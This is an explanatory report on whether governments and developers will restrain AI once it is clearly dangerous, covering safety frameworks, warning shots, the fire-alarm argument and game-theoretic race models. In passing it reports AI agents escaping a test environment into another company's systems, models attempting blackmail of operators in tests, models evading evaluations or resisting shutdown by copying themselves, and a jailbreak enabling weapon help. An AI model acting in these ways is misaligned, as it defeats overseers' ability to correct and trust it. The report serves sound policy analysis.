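# Whether strict regulation will contain AI once it becomes clearly dangerous

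## The claim and the five conditions it depends on

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train computer models that can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some of the people who study or build these models think that later versions could cause a catastrophe. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the feared disasters into two kinds. The first is large-scale misuse and accidents. For example, a small group might get expert guidance from an AI model on making a biological weapon that it could never have made unaided. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that clash with human interests and resists correction. People fear this because it is difficult to specify exactly what a system should do, and almost any goal gives the system a reason to keep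 itself running and gather resources. If the system were far more capable than its overseers, they might be unable to stop it.

Many people accept all this but still expect no catastrophe, because they think governments will regulate AI strictly and developers will hold back once the danger is clear. This report calls their view the late-response claim: societies will restrain AI sufficiently once it is clearly dangerous, even if they do little before then. The claim is attractive because, if it is true, nobody has to settle today how dangerous AI will become or give up the technology's benefits to avoid a harm that may never arrive.

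Roman Yampolskiy's survey of objections to worrying about AI, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), lists this idea as "AI Regulation Will Prevent Problems". He replies in one sentence that laws against hacking, computer viruses and spam have performed so poorly that it would be unreasonable to rely on law here. This is too quick, because spam never threatened to kill anyone, and the late-response claim is about what governments do when they think something might. But his examples do raise a real difficulty, because a strict law can still fail to restrain the people who matter most.

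### Pichai's version

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, made the claim in June 2025, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him for his "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI destroys human civilisation. Fridman put his own at about 10%, but Pichai gave no figure. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai said that an organisation whose people all work towards one goal can achieve pretty much anything, but that it is "very tough to organize all of humanity that way". If p(doom) really is high, he expects a time when "all of humanity is aligned in making sure that's not the case", which he said gives the risk a "self-modulating aspect".

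The transcript gives two versions of his next remark. In the body of the interview, he thinks "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". The highlights at the top put "that doesn't mean" before those words, which makes the remark close to a denial. The difference doesn't affect his argument, which only concerns what happens if the risk is high.

The strongest argument that strict regulation will contain AI once it becomes clearly dangerous is as follows. A catastrophe would also harm the people who build AI and the people who govern, so nobody with power over the technology gains by letting one happen. Danger grows with capability, which people can observe, so alarming events should come before fatal ones. Once alarmed, legislatures can pass measures they would not have considered a year earlier. People also have to build the dangerous system, which takes chips, electricity, money and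 many decisions they can decline to make.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, reduced the last step to advice about doomsday computers: "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected them to turn the computers off. But by 2023 he was warning of an existential risk from AI, mainly through malicious use.

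Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this family of arguments as a series of checkpoints at which people could intervene. People can decide whether to build a superintelligence (an AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task), whether to give it the resources it runs on, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down. Swoboda and colleagues have little confidence in any checkpoint after a superintelligence exists, because it could foresee the shutdown and copy itself elsewhere. Almost everything therefore depends on the decision whether to build it. They point out that, at this first checkpoint, the argument assumes people can recognise a dangerous system before they build it and will cooperate to stop everyone else from building it.

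Pichai passes over the first of these assumptions, going straight from the risk being high to humanity acting on it without saying how humanity finds out. A society responds to the danger it perceives, so if perception lags behind the real danger, the correction comes late. The second assumption is also doubtful. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, objects that humanity "is not a single mind but billions of them", spread over countries and corporations that each have their own objective.

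### Governments and developers

Pichai was clearer about who should act in an earlier interview than on the podcast. In March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. An interviewer asked Pichai why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports his answer that others might not stop and that "there is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved". Pichai thought AI "too important an area not to regulate". In the same interview he took hope from a comparison with climate change, another danger that affects everyone.

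Together, the two remarks mean that humanity will align but Google will not stop first, which is a more modest claim than the podcast version. People often combine two separate predictions here, that states will regulate and that developers will restrain themselves. A company knows its own systems and can act within days, but it has no power over its rivals. Governments can bind every company on their territory, though they move slowly and depend on others to tell them what the systems can do.

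The developers who matter most are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the text of a state law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or sets out to train, a broad general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting later rounds of training. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties.

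People who expect these companies to restrain themselves will point to their safety frameworks, which are published policies stating a developer's danger thresholds and what it will do when a model reaches them. A danger threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or government is supposed to act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the AI site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes such thresholds as "pre-defined points above which additional mitigations are deemed necessary". Setting them in advance matters because a company with a finished model and waiting customers has a strong incentive to decide that the danger is tolerable.

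At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, promised to publish such frameworks. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) records the strongest part of the promise: if a company cannot keep the risk below its threshold, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Governments at the summit also committed to working out shared thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists the abilities they had in mind: helping malicious actors acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight. These match the two kinds of disaster above.

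The Seoul promise was voluntary, and Bengio, who welcomed it, said at the time that regulation would have to accompany it. Employees of frontier AI companies have since explained why. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company, and each country, as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The pressure on countries is a problem for anyone who hopes that states will end the race between developers. A national law can end the competition between two firms in California, but it does nothing about the competition between the United States and China, and a government may think such a law would make it lose. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown for this reason.

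Willingness has still grown among the AI laboratories. Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, went well beyond what Pichai had said in 2023. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that he proposed a US standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown if it found major risks. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within a nine-hour span on one Saturday in September 2026. Swoboda and colleagues had drawn a pessimistic lesson from 2023, when no laboratory joined the proposed pause. A defender of the late-response claim can fairly answer that the danger was not clear in 2023 and that the mood changed when it became clearer. But an endorsement is easy to give, and shortly afterwards TechRadar's *AI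 companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none of the companies had yet named a forthcoming model that it would delay as part of the initiative.

Another risk is that each side waits for the other to act. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, written by the campaigners behind If Anyone Builds It, reports that policymakers they meet in Washington believe the companies have AI under control, while people in the industry tell them that regulation will fix the problem. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from a party to the dispute, but Pichai's two remarks fit it fairly well.

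### What has to go right

For the late-response claim to come true, five conditions have to hold.

The first condition is that clear warning signs must precede irreversible harm. The sign may be a laboratory measurement or a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt strong measures. One candidate came in 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a closed test environment and, according to Ramos in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, got into the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. There would be no warning if the first unmistakable sign were the catastrophe itself, or if a system hid what it could do. To address the second possibility, California's legislators required developers to report when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that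 raises catastrophic risk.

Agreement means that the people who decide on regulation see the signs as evidence of danger. When the heads of the AI companies called for restraint in September 2026, US Vice President JD Vance found it "a little bit weird" that they were begging for regulation and, TechRadar reports, likened it to "a bit of a Trojan horse". His suspicion has some basis, since rules written with the biggest laboratories in mind can burden smaller competitors, and a warning from an interested party is weak evidence. But his reaction also shows that events that persuade an engineer may not persuade a vice president. The science may not settle the matter either, because AI models keep showing abilities that their developers failed to predict.

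The next condition is action, meaning strict rules and real restraint. A law can fall well short of that, as California's does. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It defines a catastrophe as, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. But it lets each company define its own thresholds, and it sets no level of danger above which training a model is prohibited.

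The speed condition is that the measures come in time. The same law took almost nine months from proposal to enactment, and its first yearly review of who counts as a frontier developer is not due until 1 January 2027. That is fast for a legislature, but whether it is fast enough depends on how quickly AI advances. *Pacing the Frontier* warns that once AI systems automate AI research, capabilities could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. It also says that the tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier do not yet exist, so a government that became convinced of the danger tomorrow would first have to develop them.

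The last condition is reach, meaning that the measures must bind the least careful actors. Open-weight models make this hard. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine what it does with an input. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, as Meta did with Llama 3, so anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model. If someone discovers a danger after release, the developer cannot recall the copies. California's law also concentrates on the frontier, the most advanced models, to spare smaller companies. The legislature conceded in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

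### Why likely steps can make an unlikely whole

Each of these conditions may well look probable. The trouble is that the claim needs all of them. Here is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that each condition has an 80% chance of holding and that they are independent, so that whether one holds reveals nothing about the others. The chance that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

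or about one in three. To get even odds on the whole chain, each step would need a chance of about 87%. To get 90% on the whole, each would need about 98%.

The conditions are not independent, though, and this strengthens the case for the claim. One shocking event can serve as the warning, settle the argument among decision-makers, get a strict law through a legislature and speed up the response. Suppose such an event has a 50% chance of happening, and each condition has a 95% chance of holding if it happens and a 65% chance if it doesn't. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is about 44%, up from 33% if they were independent. If the conditions always held or failed together, it would be 80%.

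Dependence between the conditions can also work against the claim. The clearest signs of danger may come last, so that an event shocking enough to convince everybody leaves the least time to act. Such an event makes agreement more likely but a fast enough response less likely, and the chance that all five conditions hold can drop below a third. A careful forecaster would therefore estimate how likely each condition is given that the earlier ones have held, then multiply those chances, which gives the right answer however the conditions depend on one another.

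Two further points favour the optimist. A society that ignores one warning shot may act on the next, provided that the first did no irreversible harm. If each of two independent attempts has a 33% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 55%. And even if one of the five conditions fails, catastrophe might still be avoided, because AI might turn out less dangerous than feared, or engineers might make it safe without any law.

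Measurements of AI systems are mainly evidence about warning, and polls and forecasts are mainly evidence about agreement. Formal models and laboratory experiments can isolate why competitors who share a danger act or fail to act. The record of earlier technologies and the conduct of companies and governments in 2026 show how strong the action was and how long it took. Evidence about reach has to come from the means of enforcement, and it must show whether an inspector could find a developer who intends to evade the rules and whether anyone could then make that developer stop.

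## Arguments for and against waiting for clear danger

The case for waiting until AI is clearly dangerous has three premises:

1. People in power look ahead, at least some of the time, and take advice from experts.
2. AI will become more capable over years and in public view, so people will see weaker models fail before stronger ones exist.
3. Nobody wants AI to kill them, so politicians who come to fear it will have voters behind them.

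The conclusion is that societies will regulate AI as it becomes more powerful and tighten the rules as the danger becomes clearer. If so, many stories of AI catastrophe start from the false assumption that humanity won't pay attention.

By November 2023, optimists had good evidence that clear danger from AI would lead to strict regulation. That year, leading AI scientists signed a statement warning of the risk of extinction from AI, Congress held a hearing on AI risk, the UK hosted a summit on AI safety, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI. All this happened when AI had done little harm and had barely affected the economy, so clearly dangerous AI should provoke a stronger response.

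The public might instead pay little attention to early disasters. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded an organisation that tests AI models for deception, wrote a scenario in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people and, in another incident, a model tries to escape from its data centre. In the scenario, people forget each event as quickly as they forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert, a researcher, found this implausible. He replied that everyone understands oil spills and one spill doesn't make people expect many more, whereas these deaths would come from a new and poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year. Schubert is probably right that people would be frightened, but they would still have to agree on what to do.

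Expert advice may not settle whether AI has become clearly dangerous. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, are optimistic about AI safety, but in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) they predict that experts are unlikely to reach a consensus about AI's risks because the opposing camps imagine such different dangers. A government that wants to follow expert advice will therefore have to choose between the camps.

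The argument also depends on the rules working, and even people who expect strong regulation often doubt that they will. In 1998 the US Congress passed a copyright law that made it illegal to break digital locks, even for people who infringed no copyright. Critics say that it discouraged research on encryption and so made computers less secure. An AI law could fail in a similar way, for example by requiring tests for deception that a deceptive model can pass. Optimists reply that researchers would discover the flaw and regulators would then fix it, which is reasonable if the first failure leaves time for a second attempt.

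Rules can also be loosened. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, although AI models had become much more capable since Biden signed it. This makes the government activity of 2023 weaker evidence than it first seemed that strict regulation will come once AI is clearly dangerous, because some of that activity depended on an order the next president could revoke. It doesn't refute the claim, since few people in government thought AI was clearly dangerous at the time.

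### Slow adoption and existing rules

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic for a different reason. They call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They expect most of its harms and benefits to come from its use rather than its invention. Organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and regulators often require proof that it is safe. Society should therefore have years to notice and correct problems.

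The evidence in "AI as Normal Technology" is mostly about how slowly people change their habits. A review of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as which defendants will commit another crime, found that most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. When hospitals tried a more complex tool for detecting sepsis, it missed two thirds of the cases. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images), but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

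Narayanan and Kapoor also expect regulation to stop companies from competing by cutting corners on safety, as it did in American meatpacking and on steamboats. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. But they admit that regulators have been slow to act on social media. When a self-driving car hits someone, everyone can see which company is responsible, but it is much harder to prove that an app's feed has harmed its users. Some AI disasters could be just as hard to attribute. If a terrorist released a virus, for example, investigators might never establish how much an AI model had helped.

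The weakest step in the argument for waiting is the claim that harm comes mainly from use. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems from a test environment in 2026, without a hospital or bank having to adopt them first. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything either. So slow adoption gives society time to deal with accidents in careful organisations, but much less time to deal with misuse.

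They say less about loss of control, which they call a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the question. But watching an asteroid doesn't bring it closer, whereas one of the main ways to find out what a more capable AI system will do is to build it.

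Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations will try an AI system on minor jobs before they trust it with important ones, so a system that behaves dangerously will fail early. A system that behaved well only while people were checking it would pass these trials. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, but in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), written with forecasters who expect very rapid progress, they agree that on the current path AI systems will stay misaligned (acting against what people intend), "often in ways that aren't detected by evaluations".

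In the joint essay, both camps accept that AI would stop being a normal technology if, within a decade, companies deployed systems that could do virtually everything the best humans can do, only faster and cheaper. They disagree about how soon such systems will be developed. The three forecasters' median dates are 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer, because they think AI would have to learn through slow contact with the real world. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which they do the research that improves their successors. That would therefore undermine slow adoption as a reason to wait.

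Even a normal technology can do a lot of damage before governments regulate it. The journalist Derek Thompson lists an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation as part of the normal historical pattern. Societies could survive that period with steamboats because each explosion killed a limited number of people and everyone else could demand better boilers. The argument for waiting until AI is clearly dangerous assumes that its early accidents will also be limited enough for people to survive and demand changes.

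Instead of strict regulation, Narayanan and Kapoor want what they call resilience, which includes securing hospital computers and checking orders for synthetic DNA. They think restricting the models themselves would gain only a few months, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the most capable ones. But they admit that resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, which the United States does badly. Both camps support more transparency and independent audits, for example, but when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, they had yet to see concrete federal action on either. They predict that if governments neglect resilience, policymakers will be forced into harsher measures that work less well. This prediction supports the claim that strict regulation will come, but counts against the claim that it will be enough to contain AI.

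### Why there may be no alarm

The best-known argument against waiting is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which begins with a 1968 psychology experiment. Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care reported it only 10% of the time. Everyone wanted to look calm, so each person saw others looking calm and concluded that there was no emergency.

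Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows, so people can leave without looking foolish. The alarm does this even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, since most alarms are false.

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no event will create general agreement that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the general abilities of a human, is close. People will always be able to dispute the signs by saying that the latest achievement was easier than it looked. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a computer could play chess without general intelligence. Insiders also misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told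 his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

These examples were chosen because the experts were wrong, so they cannot show how often experts miss what is coming. Yudkowsky also cites a survey of AI researchers. One group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years, while another gave the same chance that they would be able to do every task within 44 years, though the two questions are nearly the same. A reader commented on the essay that the first group had already answered questions about particular occupations, which may have led them to give a later date for all occupations. Still, experts whose forecasts differ by 77 years depending on which question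 they are asked could not reliably warn the public.

The argument has a more serious limitation when people apply it to regulation. Yudkowsky was explaining why researchers would not agree that AGI was near, but governments can act because an AI system has done something frightening, without knowing when AGI will arrive. He also predicted that people would never be able to say AGI was imminent without fear of looking foolish. That prediction has held up poorly, since the heads of the largest laboratories now discuss the dangers of advanced AI in public. But people who can discuss the danger openly still need to know when to act, and AI still has no signal for that.

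Another reader suggested how to make such an alarm. People obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so a society could choose a signal in advance, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and train itself to respond. Danger thresholds are an attempt to do this. If governments and developers agree beforehand what a certain test result means, they don't have to settle it when the result arrives. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky, but it requires work before the danger is clear, and people who are waiting tend to put that work off.

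### How people could misread a warning

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, thinks the idea of a warning shot is confused. Branwen's *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People who say they will worry once there is a warning shot are saying only that they will worry once an event convinces them to, and they rarely describe that event in advance.

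Gwern's example is Sydney, the persona of an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its users. Sydney could not carry out the threats, so people found them funny and Microsoft patched the software. He expects this to happen often. An AI that tries to deceive people and fails will look incompetent, much as a small child who threatens to kill an adult looks comical. After a near miss, people can conclude that they were lucky or that the danger was exaggerated, and those who want to carry on have a reason to prefer the second conclusion. Investigators of plane crashes and factory explosions often find earlier faults that people had learned to ignore because nothing bad had followed.

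Gwern's argument works best for near misses, because he defines a warning shot as an event in which nothing bad happens. This report also counts events that do real harm, and nobody would treat 1,000 deaths as a joke. His argument therefore doesn't rule out that a small disaster would prompt strict regulation, even though Sydney didn't.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares doubt this too. Their case, set out in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is roughly as follows:

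1. An AI system capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes that left people time to stop it.
2. Any AI disaster that people survive will therefore come from a much weaker system.
3. People will draw lessons about weaker systems from it.
4. So the disaster may not lead them to stop anyone from building the stronger one.

Suppose a terrorist makes a biological weapon with the help of an AI model, after tricking the model into ignoring its safety training. Most people would expect a crackdown, but the AI companies could argue that the real problem was the terrorist, and that the world now needs better AI to defend against pandemics. They could also argue that the trick worked only because the model was not capable enough to detect it, so the solution is a smarter model. Both arguments are partly true, which would make them harder for a legislature to dismiss.

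The first premise is doubtful if AI improves gradually. There could be many systems between those too weak to do much harm and those too strong to stop, including some that attempt something terrible and fail. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people will have stopped paying attention by then, because an attempt only slightly more competent than the last attracts little notice. AI models have already tried to blackmail their operators in laboratory tests, and the public reacted with little concern in 2025. This is a fair description of 2025, but a less accurate one of September 2026, when the heads of the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace.

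A disaster can also lead to a useful law even if people draw the wrong lesson from it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves cite the United States' overthrow of the government of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although that government had had little to do with them. Some officials had already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them the chance. A minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, provided that people in government had prepared for it. Without preparation the chance may pass, as Yudkowsky and Soares think it did when COVID-19 did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous.

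Opponents of waiting also question whether people would learn enough from an accident to prevent the next one. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could identify the probable causes and change the design. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually cannot say what went wrong inside it, and retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. This is a problem for optimists who expect regulators to keep correcting their rules. Regulators could ban further training without knowing the cause of an accident, but they would need to know the cause to write a rule that makes training safe.

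### Many small incidents

Perhaps no single event has to persuade everybody. People often change their minds because evidence accumulates, and each new incident makes the others harder to explain away. To use invented numbers, suppose a legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that each alarming incident is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. Each incident then doubles the odds, which start at 1 to 19. One incident raises the legislator's estimate only to about 10%, but five raise the odds to 32 to 19 and the estimate to about 63%.

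This calculation holds only if the incidents are independent and the legislator takes each one seriously. If all five happened in artificial laboratory tests, the legislator can dismiss them all for the same reason, and they may count for little more than one. The legislator may also get used to them. If each incident seems only 1.1 times as likely in a dangerous world, five of them raise the estimate from 5% to about 8%. So the two sides disagree about whether later incidents will look like new evidence or more of the same. Incidents that differ in kind, involve several developers and harm outsiders should persuade more people than a long run of similar test results.

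A series of incidents could also create some of the common knowledge that Yudkowsky thinks is missing. People who stay quiet after the first incident can watch how others respond and speak up more safely after the second. But this takes time, so it helps most if AI advances slowly.

### When control is easy and when it is hard

Even if the warnings persuade people, they may do so too late. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government could change it cheaply but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

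An example from Narayanan and Kapoor gives the optimist a good reason to be wary of acting early. In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of encryption software and proposed that it should always have a way to read private messages, because it feared that criminals would hide their plans. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The example suggests that the early restrictions would have done more harm than good if they had lasted.

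People who favor waiting for clear danger accept that control will be more expensive once the harm is obvious, but they assume it will still be possible. That is true for many technologies. A government can recall cars or close a chemical plant, and the main cost is money. With AI, some consequences of delay are irreversible. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, and a system able to resist correction might prevent anyone from switching it off.

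Collingridge advised preferring decisions that can be reversed if they turn out to be wrong. For AI, this means early measures that impose little burden if the danger proves imaginary and keep strict measures available if it proves real. The two camps in Asterisk already agree on several. Both want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during training, the law to protect whistleblowers, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They also agree that rapid progress kept secret inside a company could be catastrophic. The agreed measures would help governments see the danger sooner, which addresses the first half of the dilemma. They would do less about the second half, because a government that sees the danger still needs some means of stopping a developer.

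### Trusting other people to act

The late-response claim can also undermine itself, because people who believe that others will deal with AI once it becomes dangerous have less reason to prepare for it themselves. If enough people think this way, nobody will have prepared. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that even their own book, which they wrote as an alarm, may lead readers to conclude that people have now been warned and that things will be fine without their help.

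Game theorists study a simple version of this called the volunteer's dilemma, in which adding people who could raise an alarm makes it more likely that nobody does. Suppose that anyone who raises the alarm loses 1 point, and that everyone loses 10 points if nobody raises it. Suppose also that everyone raises it with the same probability, and that nobody could do better by changing theirs. Each person must then face a 10% chance that nobody else will raise the alarm, because that makes the expected loss from staying silent equal to the 1 point lost by raising it. In a group of two, each person therefore stays silent 10% of the time, and the chance that both do is 1%. In a group of ten, each person stays silent about 77% of the time, and the chance that all ten do is nearly 8%.

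But trust can also make people more willing to cooperate. In the volunteer's dilemma, one person's effort replaces everyone else's, so trusting others to act gives each person a reason not to. Slowing down AI development is different, because a company that slows down alone mostly just falls behind its rivals, while a slowdown by all of them might work. A company is therefore more willing to hold back if it trusts the others to do the same, and believing that everyone will cooperate could help make it true. That belief would have to be about particular companies keeping to a particular agreement, because a general confidence that humanity will rally gives a company no reason to think its rivals will stop when it does.

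## Formal models of competition between careful and careless developers

Whether a company should slow down depends on what its rivals will do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. A simple game with invented numbers shows when fear of a shared disaster is enough to make competitors careful.

Two developers race for a prize worth 100, and each chooses either to be careful or to hurry:

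- If both are careful, each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong.
- If only one hurries, it wins 90% of the time.
- If both hurry, each wins half the time.
- Whenever a developer wins by hurrying, there is a 20% chance of disaster. Nobody then gets the prize, and each developer loses L.

The table shows what a developer can expect on average.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
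| Developer is careful | 50 | 10 − 0.18L |
| Developer hurries | 72 − 0.18L | 40 − 0.2L |

For example, a developer that hurries against a careful rival can expect 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × L), or 72 − 0.18L. Being careful would get it 50, so hurrying is better if L is below about 122. Against a rival that hurries, it can expect 40 − 0.2L from hurrying and 10 − 0.18L from being careful, so hurrying is better if L is below 1,500.

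If L is below about 122, both developers therefore hurry, although both would be better off if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If L is above 1,500, both are careful. If L is between 122 and 1,500, each developer does best by copying the other. "All careful" and "all hurry" are then both stable, because neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone.

The upper limit is so high because one developer's care does little good if its rival hurries. Being careful lowers the chance of disaster only from 20% to 18%, but it lowers the careful developer's chance of winning the race from 50% to 10%.

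Seeing the danger therefore makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose an alarming event raises both developers' estimate of L from 100 to 1,000. They could now both hold back, but if both are hurrying when it happens, neither gains by stopping first.

An optimist can reply that greater danger also reduces how much the developers need to trust each other. If L is 200, a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 65% likely to be careful too. If L is 1,000, a 6% chance is enough. Two developers that both expect a terrible disaster should therefore find it fairly easy to agree.

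People who want their own country to win the AI race often assume that it is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disagrees, arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it increases the risks. In the game above, which view is right depends on how bad the disaster is compared with the prize.

### A developer that doesn't see the danger

Restraint is much harder if only one developer is worried. Suppose L is 1,000 and one developer thinks a hurried win has only a 2% chance of causing disaster, while the other correctly puts it at 20%. If its rival is careful, the complacent developer expects about 70 from hurrying and 50 from being careful. If its rival hurries, it expects 29 from hurrying and −8 from being careful. It therefore hurries whatever its rival does.

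The worried developer can predict that its rival will hurry. It expects to lose 160 if it hurries too and 170 if it is careful, so it hurries. An outsider who sees both companies racing might wrongly conclude that neither believes in the danger.

With L at 1,000, a developer whose rival is careful will be careful too only if it thinks the risk is above about 4%. If its rival hurries, that threshold rises to about 27%. A warning that persuades one developer but leaves its rival's estimate below 4% may therefore change neither developer's behaviour.

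A penalty could make both developers careful. The complacent developer gains at most 37 by hurrying, the difference between 29 and −8, so it will be careful if the penalty it expects for hurrying is more than 37. If regulators catch half of the developers that hurry, the fine has to be above 74. The worried developer then faces a careful rival and has no reason to hurry either.

This supports the view that strict regulation will work, because a government doesn't have to convince every developer that AI is dangerous. But the government itself has to be convinced, and it has to be able to catch and penalize developers who break the rules.

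### More rivals and more information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of a race to build dangerous AI. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it succeeds 70% of the time and causes a disaster 30% of the time.

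Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards the other teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ/(en),

where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible skill. If μ is greater than en, the chance is zero. With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five teams have an 80% chance. Halving the enmity reduces the chance for five teams to 60% and the chance for two teams to zero.

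Information about the teams' skill can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with full enmity and μ at 2, "Racing to the Precipice" gives a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows either team's skill, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. It can be careful without being overtaken only when its lead is large.

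Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own skill, only unskilled teams take big risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to win against many competitors. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams but about 1.3% with five.

*Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) presents a model in which a race is usually safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. A state that overestimates its rival may cut corners for no reason, and a state that learns it is far behind may give up. The exception is a race in which a small lead nearly guarantees victory. This helps to explain why Armstrong and colleagues take a less favourable view of information, because in their model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead.

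For a regulator, this implies that publishing evidence that AI is dangerous should encourage restraint, while publishing exactly who is ahead may encourage racing. But a test showing that a model can do something dangerous often reveals both the danger and who is ahead.

### Rivals that watch and respond

The teams in "Racing to the Precipice" each make a single decision, but real companies can change course when they see what their rivals do. "Cooperating against Catastrophe" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. In the model, safety research advances at a steady pace, and AI is harmless as long as its capabilities don't get ahead of that research. If they do, a disaster that ends both firms' profits could happen at any moment, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap grows.

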